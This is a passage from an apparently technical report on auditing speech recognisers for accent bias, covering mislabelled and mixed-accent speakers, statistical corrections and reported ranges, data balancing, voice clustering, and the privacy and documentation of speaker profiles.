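Excluding people with mixed accents makes the groups easier to interpret. This is reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether a recogniser can handle the English of people who have always lived in Lagos. But the result doesn't cover people like Tolu, who may make up a large share of a product's users in London or Toronto.

Excluding people can also distort the gap measured among those who remain. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. They guessed each applicant's race from the racial mix of the neighbourhood and dropped applicants when the guess was too uncertain. They dropped 6.5% of applicants when they required a probability of more than 50%, and 63% when they raised the threshold to 90%.

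The guesses exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and stricter thresholds tended to increase the exaggeration. A strict threshold kept mainly Black and Hispanic applicants from neighbourhoods where their own group was a large majority, and these applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Similarly, an auditor who keeps only the most clearly Nigerian voices may keep the ones that a speech recogniser transcribes least accurately.

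In some datasets, such as Common Voice, speakers who give no accent outnumber mixed speakers. An auditor can't assign them to an accent group but can still measure the recogniser's error rate on their recordings. If it gets 12% of words wrong for speakers with labels and 19% for those without, results for the labelled speakers are a poor guide to results for the rest. Equal averages would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the missing labels are harmless, because speakers with some accents could leave out the label more often than others.

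An auditor also needs to know how much the result varies by chance. Tomar ran simulated audits that chose among five ways of training a model on American census survey data. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels during training changed the recommended method 37% of the time. Rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed and a new sample of the data changed the recommendation 54% of the time. The experiment kept every label for the final evaluation, so it doesn't measure how missing labels distort a gap, but the same kind of comparison would be useful in a speech audit. If leaving out 20 mixed speakers moves the gap by two points, the auditor should check how far it moves after leaving out 20 speakers at random.

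### Splitting groups

Splitting a group can reveal a subgroup that the average hid, but each new group has fewer speakers. Herron and colleagues give a formula for how many speakers each of two groups needs:

$$n > \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers in the same group. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the auditor is willing to report a gap that isn't there or miss a real one. The auditor needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a gap of 10 points when the standard deviation is 15 points, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

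Herron and colleagues describe their test as one-sided, meaning it looks for a gap in only one direction, but a one-sided test would need only about 28 speakers. Their figure of 35 matches a two-sided test, which is also safer because Fair-Speech showed that a gap can run in an unexpected direction.

EdAcc's roughly 120 speakers would be enough for three groups of 35, but testing all of its 40 or so accents would take about 1,400. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of speakers needed, so detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 141 per group, more than EdAcc has in total. Recording each person for longer helps only up to a point, because it gives a better estimate of that person's error rate but doesn't reduce the differences between people in a group.

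Wrong labels further increase the number of speakers an audit needs. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 15-point gap takes about 16 speakers per group. If random labeling mistakes shrink the measured gap to 9 points, as in the first example, detecting it takes about 44 speakers per group.

Splitting speakers into more groups also makes the gap between the best and worst groups look larger. Suppose a recogniser has the same average error rate for every accent, and individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If an auditor divides 120 speakers into four groups of 30, the best and worst groups will differ by about 6 points on average by chance alone. With 24 groups of five, they will differ by about 26 points. These figures assume normally distributed error rates, which is only roughly true, but gaps between tiny groups would be large under any realistic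 assumption.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common ways of summarising differences between groups by simulating 5,000 people and dividing them into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares speech recognisers using one of these measures, the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. The paper excludes groups with a count below 50, which limits the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

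Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups instead and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $Y_k$ is the error rate of group $k$, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of these rates, and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the standard error of $Y_k$. In the example with 24 groups of five, both terms would average 45, leaving the correct variance of zero. On real data, a model that predicted people's incomes seemed to identify high earners more reliably in some racial and age groups than in others, but after the correction Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that it treated the groups equally.

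Testing many accents separately can also produce false alarms. If 24 groups are all equally well served, and each test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 70%. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard for significance to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps.

### Correcting for wrong labels

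If mistakes are random and the auditor knows $p$ and $q$, dividing the observed gap by $p + q - 1$ gives the true gap. In the first example, 9 divided by 0.6 is 15. A linguist could estimate $p$ and $q$ by using recordings and linguistic background profiles to check a sample of speakers against the definition of accent that the audit needs.

A small sample gives only a rough correction. If the linguist checks 50 people labelled B and finds that 35 belong there, the margin of error for $q$ is about ±0.13. Even if $p$ is known exactly, the true gap could be from about 12 to 19 points. The correction also makes the estimate less accurate if the labelling mistakes depend on fluency. When the best-understood L2 speakers call themselves American, the correction changes the observed gap of 19.7 points to 23.6, although the true gap is 11. The auditor should therefore also compare the error rates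 of correctly and incorrectly labelled people in the checked sample.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't force anyone into a single group. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it:

$$\hat{\mu}(g) = \frac{\sum_i P_i(g)\,\text{WER}_i}{\sum_i P_i(g)}$$

Here $P_i(g)$ is the probability that speaker $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\text{WER}_i$ is that speaker's error rate. A speaker with a 70% chance of having a Nigerian accent and a 30% chance of having a British one counts as 0.7 of a person in the Nigerian average and 0.3 in the British average.

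Weighting each speaker's errors by the probability that they belong to each accent group works if, among people with the same probabilities, errors are unrelated to the true group. That is doubtful for accents. Suppose 100 speakers all moved from Lagos to London at age nine. Half now sound Nigerian and have an error rate of 22%, and the other half sound British and have an error rate of 10%. If the auditor knows only their histories and gives everyone a 50% probability of having each accent, both groups average 16% and the measured gap is zero.

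The loss can be large. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to test methods that predict race from surnames and addresses. The true gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method estimated it at 24.1. Their own method estimated it at 48.5, assuming that surname is unrelated to party among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. This method may be hard to apply to accent datasets, which have no obvious equivalent of a surname.

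*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a worst-case limit on how far wrong labels can shift a group's measured error rate when the mistakes leave the group's size unchanged. If 20% of the people who belong in such a group have another label, the group's true error rate is within 20 percentage points of the measured one, provided that nobody's error rate exceeds 100%. That margin is too wide to be useful for most accent gaps, but if only 2% have the wrong label, the margin is 2 points.

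Wang and colleagues mainly use this limit to train models that remain fair to the true groups despite bad labels. Their second training method is less pessimistic because it uses a small sample with both recorded and true labels to estimate which groups people mistake for which. The method can therefore account for a bias towards socially preferable answers. It also works when the recorded label and the true group describe different things, such as country of residence and the language someone speaks at home.

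A small sample with reliable labels can also help an auditor, but how small it can be depends on the dataset. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) describes a way to calculate limits on the true gap, and tests it on 150,000 people, of whom only 1% (1,500) have reliable labels. In a speech dataset with 1,000 speakers, 1% would be only ten people. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that predicted group membership is often least accurate for the smallest groups, which limits how much such methods can reveal about them.

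### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that any single figure for the gap is "fundamentally spurious" when the data don't determine which group some people belong to. They recommend reporting every value consistent with the data. Their method is for datasets with no group labels, but the idea is easier to apply to accents because most speakers may have a clear label.

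Suppose an audit has 40 British speakers with an error rate of 10%, 30 Nigerian speakers with one of 22%, and ten people who, like Tolu, could belong to either group. The recogniser gets 6% of words wrong for five of the ten and 22% for the other five. The gap depends on where the auditor puts them:

| Treatment of the ten mixed speakers | Gap |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12.0 points |
| Count them all as British | 11.2 points |
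| Count them all as Nigerian | 10.0 points |
| Count each as half a person in both groups | 10.4 points |
| Count each as a full member of both groups | 9.2 points |
| Assign each one so as to make the gap as small as possible | 8.4 points |
| Assign each one so as to make the gap as large as possible | 12.4 points |

The auditor can report that the gap among these speakers is between 8.4 and 12.4 points. The recogniser does worse on the Nigerian group however the auditor treats the mixed speakers. With 40 mixed speakers instead of ten, split between the two error rates in the same way, the range would be 1.6 to 13.3 points. Kallus and colleagues regard such a wide range as a useful warning against drawing firm conclusions from the data.

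Government statisticians already use several of these treatments for people who report more than one race. NCES's *Managing an Identity Crisis* (2008), a guide to the race categories in American education data, lists methods that assign each person to one group, divide the person among groups, or count the person in every group they reported. The Census Bureau (2023) publishes minimum and maximum counts for detailed groups. Someone who writes "Hungarian and Romanian" is included in the maximum for both groups but not in either minimum.

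The auditor should decide which groups are plausible for each speaker before looking at the error rates. Otherwise, the auditor could easily widen or narrow the range to suit a preferred conclusion. Linguistic background profiles like EdAcc's could guide the choice of groups.

The range covers uncertainty about labels but not about which people took part. To estimate the second kind, Lin and colleagues recommend repeatedly drawing new samples of speakers from the dataset, keeping each person's recordings together. The auditor can calculate both ends of the range for every sample. In the example with ten mixed speakers, if error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the uncertainty from who took part is about 7 points either way. The range from the labels is 4 points wide in total, so recruiting more speakers would improve this audit more than settling the ten speakers'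 accents.

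## Balancing training data and grouping speakers without a single label

Developers often try to close error gaps by balancing the accents in a recogniser's training data. If the accent labels are wrong or too broad, the accents can remain unbalanced even when each label is equally represented. Some developers have therefore grouped speakers by how they sound, without using labels. Auditors can also record several facts about each speaker instead of one.

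### Quotas, repetition and weights

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to set a quota. For part of their audit, Metzger and colleagues took 100 recordings of each variety, half by women and half by men. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* describes a classifier trained with a quota of 3,000 recordings for each of two added accents. Balancing made the classifier more robust in some tests, but not consistently enough to claim a clear improvement.

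A quota wastes recordings from the larger groups. Developers can keep these and use recordings from the smaller groups more often, a method known as up-sampling. One formula sets each group's share of the training data:

$$p_k = \frac{n_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of recordings in group $k$, and $\alpha$ controls how far the developer evens out the groups. Suppose a dataset has 900 American recordings and 100 Nigerian ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the Nigerian share stays at 10%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rises to 25%. With $\alpha = 0$, it reaches 50%, because training uses each Nigerian recording nine times as often as each American one.

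Partial balancing may work better than complete equality. *Long-Tail Rebalancing for Non-Verbal Vocalization-Aware ASR* (2026) tests several values of $\alpha$ on a recogniser that also transcribes non-verbal sounds. The overall score was highest (66.25) with $\alpha = 0.5$, but the error rate on English words was 7.1%, compared with 6.3% without balancing. The lowest score (60.69) came with $\alpha = 0.75$, which lies between the best setting and no balancing, so chance may explain some of these differences.

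Developers can also weight errors instead of recordings. Ordinary training makes the average error over all recordings as small as possible. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts to speech recognition in many languages, looks for the model that does best on its worst-served group:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal settings and $L_g$ for its average error on group $g$. During training, the groups with the highest errors get the most weight. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google on a classifier for eight English accents, in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*. Average accuracy hardly changed, but its standard deviation across accents fell from 17.6 points to 9.8. Sampling every accent equally reduced it to 11.1.

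Lin and colleagues report that balancing training data often narrows error gaps by gender, age and accent. They also warn that repeating recordings from a small group can make a model fit those few speakers too closely.

### Few speakers and unlike speakers

Kim and colleagues' accent data, taken from Common Voice, included 220,000 American recordings by 4,135 speakers and 9,864 Scottish recordings by 81 speakers. A developer could use each Scottish recording 22 times to even out the totals, but would still have only 81 Scottish voices.

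Even that number is too optimistic if a few people made most of the recordings. *Neyshekar* (2026), which describes a Persian speech dataset, uses a measure called "effective contributors":

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is speaker $i$'s share of the hours. If 20 people contribute equally, the effective number is 20. If one of them supplies half the hours and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number is 3.8. The Persian part of Common Voice has 4,338 contributors, but 27 of them supply half the hours, and the effective number is about 70.

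Averages over a whole dataset can hide labels with very few speakers. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists 92,325 English speakers in Common Voice, averaging about two and a half minutes each. But the label "Germany" had only three speakers in the data that Li Xinyuan and colleagues filtered, so giving it a larger share of the training data would mostly fit a recogniser to those three voices.

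Balancing can also fail when the speakers in a group have little in common. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents, with 8 to 11 hours for each. The hours are balanced, but most of the 16 South African speakers have Zulu as their main first language, and few speak Afrikaans. The group's average error rate of 11.9% across 12 recognisers is therefore weak evidence of how well recognisers handle Afrikaans speakers. A developer who filled a training quota in the same way would also have too few Afrikaans speakers.

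Beck and colleagues are open about this, and they checked the speakers' own labels against sample recordings. They also required speakers to be at least the second generation of their family in the region. This makes each group easier to interpret, but it excludes Tolu as a British or Canadian speaker, and the test set has no Nigerian group.

### More speakers or more accents

Developers with a limited budget must choose between recording more people, recording each person for longer, and recruiting people with more varied accents. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) varied these three factors separately in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*. They trained speech recognisers for English, Spanish and Mandarin on small amounts of speech and tested them on accents missing from the training data. For English, they trained on American speakers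 and tested on people whose first language was Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese.

In one comparison, the total amount of speech stayed the same, at five hours for English and Spanish and two and a half for Mandarin. The table shows the share of characters that the recognisers got wrong:

| Speakers in training | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 60.3% |
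| 10 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% |

More speakers helped in all three languages, even though each person spoke for less time. The large improvement for Mandarin came from a recogniser that was barely usable. With more training data, going from one speaker to 15 reduced the Mandarin error rate only from 23.1% to 21.3%.

More speech per person also helped when the number of speakers stayed the same, but it couldn't make up for having only one speaker. When the researchers trained the recogniser on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American, it kept improving on American speech, but its error rate on the non-native speakers stayed at around 20%.

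The test of accent variety started with 20 Americans who each spoke for an hour. Up to four of them were then each replaced with one Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand speaker. Errors on the non-native accents fell slightly at first and then rose. Spanish followed a similar pattern, and Mandarin showed no benefit.

Yong and colleagues conclude that developers should recruit more speakers before they look for more accents. This is sensible for a new language with very little data, but the evidence on accent variety is narrow. Training on a single New Zealander is unlikely to help a recogniser much with how Vietnamese speakers pronounce English. The English test set also had only six people, one for each first language. All the test accents were deliberately left out of training, so the experiment doesn't show that a company should ignore accents it already knows it serves badly.

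### Finding badly served speakers by sound

Two experiments used clusters of similar voices in place of labels. In the first, reported in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) looked for users whom Amazon's voice assistant served badly. They had no demographic information about individual users, so they started with ZIP codes. They compared ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category, which they don't name, with all the others. The error rate was 41.7% higher in the 431 selected ZIP codes, but these supplied only 0.8% of the speech.

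They then grouped users by voice:

1. A model trained to recognise speakers computed an embedding from the wake word, such as "Alexa", at the start of each command.
2. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each user.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the users into 50 groups of similar voices.
4. The researchers ranked the groups by how confident the recogniser was in its transcripts, and selected the lowest 10% of groups.

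The selected groups made up 10% of the population, and their error rate was 65% higher than everyone else's. Clustering therefore identified a larger and worse-served group than ZIP codes did. But the two comparisons used different datasets, and the researchers chose the clusters because the recogniser performed poorly on them, so a large gap was expected. They also don't know who is in the selected groups, which could include people with a particular accent, children, or anyone with a poor microphone.

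Labels based on ZIP codes were still useful for training. When Dheram and colleagues raised the share of speech from the badly served ZIP codes from 0.8% to 9%, the relative gap fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. When they instead gave the recogniser the ZIP-code group of each recording, the gap fell to 38.5%. Doing both gave 40.0%, no better than the second method alone.

They suspected that ZIP codes were a poor guide to accent, so they trained a classifier to tell recordings from the two groups of ZIP codes apart by sound. It confidently assigned only 40% of the recordings from the badly served ZIP codes to that group. The share depends on how much confidence they required, but many people there apparently didn't have the accent the label was meant to represent.

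Veliche and Fung (2023) had even less information in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, because Meta's privacy rules kept them from using ZIP codes, demographic labels or embeddings as inputs in training. They cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces, sorted these into 50 clusters of similar voices, and gave the recogniser only the cluster number along with each recording. They marked the cluster as unknown in a tenth of cases so the recogniser could later work without a cluster number.

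They tested it on voice commands from 867 people who had described their own backgrounds:

| Group | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| English spoken at home | 7.23% | 6.88% |
| Native, north-eastern US | 7.25% | 6.90% |
| Native, southern US | 7.42% | 6.86% |
| Native, outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% |
| Non-native | 8.52% | 8.44% |

The error rate for people who speak English at home fell by 4.84% in relative terms, or about a third of a percentage point. Southerners improved more, and non-native speakers hardly improved at all. All the groups in the table did better, but the gap between non-native speakers and north-easterners grew from 1.27 to 1.54 percentage points, so the method did not consistently make the recogniser fairer.

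Veliche and Fung also plotted some of the test recordings to see what the clusters captured. Native speakers from outside the US were separate from non-native ones, but speakers from different US regions overlapped, as did ethnic groups. Men and women were the most clearly separated. They conclude that region and ethnicity are poor indicators of accent. That may be true, but the embeddings came from a model trained to tell individual voices apart. Such embeddings could easily reflect the pitch of someone's voice but not a southern vowel.

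Kim and colleagues compared labels and clusters directly. They searched a huge collection of YouTube speech for Indian accents, first with a classifier that had learned from recordings labelled "Indian", and then with clusters from a model that had learned only from other accents. They trained a recogniser further on each selection and tested it on Indian speakers:

| Extra training speech | Error rate |
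|---|---|
| Random, without Indian accents | 16.2% |
| Random | 15.2% |
| Indian accents found by clustering | 14.4% |
| Indian accents found with labels | 13.7% |

The clusters gave about half the benefit of the labels, and neither method made the recogniser noticeably worse on American speech. So similar-sounding speech seems to help, as it did for the African accents in AccentFold, and imperfect labels can be good enough to find it.

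The labels were imperfect. Kim and colleagues listened to a sample of the recordings labelled "US" that appeared among the Indian ones on a plot, and thought they all sounded more Indian than American. They attribute the mismatch to labels based on speakers' locations, but Common Voice contributors choose their own accent labels. Some of these contributors may have been Indian immigrants who consider themselves American. The researchers also knew which accent they expected to hear, and they don't report how many recordings they checked.

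### Removing accent from the model

Removing accent information from a recogniser might make it fairer if accent causes errors. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tried this on an older version of wav2vec 2.0, with 100 Common Voice recordings for each of seven accent labels. He looked for the patterns in the model's internal numbers that best distinguished the accents and halved their strength during transcription.

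The average error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents grew from 21.3 points to 21.7. Error rates rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, but hardly changed for the US group. These differences are too small to establish that removing accent information widens gaps, but they don't suggest that it narrows them. Parekh suggests that the model uses the same information to distinguish accents and speech sounds. A recogniser that can't detect a speaker's accent may therefore also be worse at identifying which vowel the speaker intended.

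### Five records of one speaker

Clusters and internal patterns can improve a recogniser, but an auditor has to tell people which speakers it fails. The table shows five ways to describe Tolu without reducing her to one label. It assumes she is 30 and moved to Toronto at 25. The distances in the fourth row are invented.

| Method | Tolu's record | Could she recognise herself in it? |
|---|---|---|
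| Several labels | "Nigerian" and "England English" | Yes, in her own words |
| Background profile | Yoruba and English from birth; Lagos, then London from 9 and Toronto from 25; English at work, both languages with family | Yes, though it doesn't say how she sounds |
| Separate attributes | Started English at 0; 21 years in the UK and Canada; has another first language | In the facts, but not in a predicted error rate |
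| Acoustic distance | 1.4 from a Lagos speaker, 0.9 from a London one, 1.6 from a Toronto one | Only if someone explains which sounds differ |
| Location history | Lagos 30%, London 53%, Toronto 17% | In the places, but perhaps not in the percentages |

The last column is a judgement, and members of the same community might judge differently. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) points out that speakers may disagree about how, or even whether, technology should represent their language.

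**Several labels** per speaker measure which accents a person claims. Common Voice already accepts more than one, so they take almost no effort to collect. They are harder to analyze, because Tolu would belong to both the Nigerian and the English group, and the auditor would have to report a range for the gap.

**A background profile** records a person's history with languages and places, as EdAcc's questionnaire does. It lets auditors form different groups for different questions, but the form is longer and many people won't finish it. *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location* (van Leeuwen and Orr, 2016) describes a Dutch phone app with 53 questions about the speaker. Only about half of the participants said where they came from, and 31% gave their year of birth. Auditors can't tell from even a complete profile how someone pronounces a sound, as the three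 unusual Dutch students in Utrecht showed.

**Regression on separate attributes.** This estimates how much each part of a profile is associated with errors when the others stay the same. A simple version is

$$\text{WER}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 Y_i + \beta_3 F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $A_i$ is the age at which speaker $i$ started English, $Y_i$ is the number of years spent in the UK or Canada, $F_i$ is 1 for people with another first language and 0 for everyone else, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. Suppose the estimates are 14 for $\beta_0$, 0.4 for $\beta_1$, −0.2 for $\beta_2$ and 3 for $\beta_3$. Tolu's predicted error rate is then 14 + 0 − 4.2 + 3 = 12.8%. Nobody had to decide whether she is Nigerian or British.

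The method needs many speakers, and attributes that overlap less than ethnicity and first language did in Fair-Speech. An auditor can add a direct measure of speech, such as dialect density.

**Acoustic distance.** This measures how differently two people pronounce a language. Instead of using embeddings, McGhee, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements*, estimate the positions of a speaker's tongue, lips and jaw from the recording, along with a measure of voicing and nasality. They then pair each point from one speaker with a point from the other so that the total distance is as small as possible:

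$$d(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a way of pairing the points. If one speaker's tongue is at positions 1 and 4 and the other's at 2 and 6, the best pairing matches 1 with 2 and 4 with 6, for an average distance of 1.5. The two speakers don't need to say the same sentences.

The method matched the accent label 94% of the time on Scottish, English and Irish speakers. Unlike an embedding, it could also identify which sounds differed between speakers. Much of the difference between a speaker from Dublin and one from Stockton-on-Tees was in the "r" of words like "airport", which the Dubliner seemed to pronounce and the other speaker did not. An auditor could use this to link a recogniser's errors to particular sounds.

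The method was most accurate with about seven and a half minutes of speech per person, three times what the average English contributor gives Common Voice. McGhee and colleagues tested only three broad accents, so it might work less well on Tolu. The auditor also has to choose reference speakers. If the only reference is a speaker of Received Pronunciation, everyone else's score measures how non-standard they sound. Measuring Tolu against speakers from Lagos, London and Toronto would be fairer and more informative.

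**Location history.** Van Leeuwen and Orr propose describing an accent by where a person has lived and when. In simplified form, the weight of a place $x$ is

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_t w(t)\,\mathbf{1}[x_t = x]}{\sum_t w(t)}$$

where $x_t$ is where the person lived at age $t$, the bracketed term is 1 if that was $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $w(t)$ represents how easily people pick up an accent at that age. If every year counts equally, Tolu gets the percentages in the table. If the years before 12 count three times as much, Lagos rises to 50%, London falls to 41% and Toronto to 9%. Nobody knows the right weights, and they probably differ between people.

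Van Leeuwen and Orr warn against averaging the places a speaker has lived into one point on a map. Someone who has lived on both American coasts would be placed in the middle of the country. With equal weights, the average of Tolu's coordinates is in the Atlantic, off Portugal.

Location also leaves out much of what shapes an accent. Anwar and a white neighbour could have lived in Southall for the same length of time and still speak very differently. Van Leeuwen and Orr recognise that class and ethnic background matter too, but they restrict their proposal to place and had not yet tested it on recordings. The Dutch app, however, asks speakers to mark their own accent on a map and asks listeners to mark it too. An auditor could compare both answers with where the speaker has lived.

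### Identification and profiling

Each answer that makes a speaker's profile more useful also makes the speaker easier to identify. Suppose a public dataset has 100,000 speakers, of whom 500 were born in Nigeria. Perhaps 25 of those live in Toronto, five of the 25 are about 30, and only one of the five, Tolu, moved to London at nine. A colleague who knew these facts about Tolu could find her recordings without knowing the name she registered under, and then read the rest of her answers.

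Removing the profile doesn't solve the problem, because people reveal a lot about themselves when they talk, as the "Trans-Atlantic" speaker in EdAcc did when talking about Ukraine. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) recommend cutting identifying details from both the transcript and the audio. Some datasets remove them only from the transcript.

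A voice can also identify the speaker. Software can disguise it, but Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues report that such methods have had limited success or noticeably reduce sound quality. A disguise that changed someone's vowels would also make the recording useless for an accent audit. The software could also protect speakers with some accents less well than others. *VoxAnon* (2026) provides data for testing this, including 1,000 speakers, balanced by gender and accent, for training programs that try to identify disguised voices. Building it required verified accent labels, so checking whether privacy protection is fair also involves collecting personal information.

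A dataset can also harm people who never contributed to it. Anyone with recordings and detailed accent labels can train a program to guess where a stranger grew up. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention speech software that screens job applicants and systems that monitor prisoners' phone calls, either of which could be used to infer nationality or ethnicity from an accent. Even an inaccurate program could do harm, since an applicant could be rejected because of a wrong guess.

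Meta's use of anonymous clusters avoids collecting sensitive labels for training, but Veliche and Fung still needed people's self-descriptions to find out who had benefited. A dataset's owners could keep full profiles private, let approved researchers use them for audits, and publish results only for reasonably large groups. They could also release age bands instead of ages, or countries instead of cities. Each step makes it harder for outsiders to check an audit, and replacing "Lagos, then London" with "lived abroad" would remove the information that made the profile useful.

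### What dataset documentation should record

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and drew up a list of questions for their creators. Among other things, they ask how a dataset defines its groups, how many speakers and hours each group has, whether people switch languages, and whether speakers agreed to the release of their personal details. For accent labels, useful documentation would include:

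- the exact question speakers answered, any fixed options, and whether they could give several answers or none
- the speakers' original words, if they agreed to publish them, next to any normalised label and the rule behind it
- who assigned or checked the labels, and what they knew about the speakers
- the number of speakers, hours and effective contributors for each label
- differences between groups in microphones, background noise and type of speech

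Recording conditions belong on the list because they can correlate with accent labels. Van Leeuwen and Orr cite a study of VoxForge, another volunteer speech collection, in which a model identified the accent label perfectly from one second of silence in each recording. Silence contains no speech, so the model must have relied on differences in equipment or background noise.

*TutlAit v1* (2026), which describes a dataset of Tamazight, a Berber language of Morocco, does part of this well. It states that speakers chose their own accent labels and that no linguist checked them. It also warns that two of the four varieties have too few recordings to use on their own (22 and 28 files). But its acknowledgement of volunteers lists each registered contributor's name, accent, region and amount of speech. In varieties this small, those details could be enough to match a person to a recording. Publishing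 the names separately from the accents would have acknowledged the volunteers just as well.
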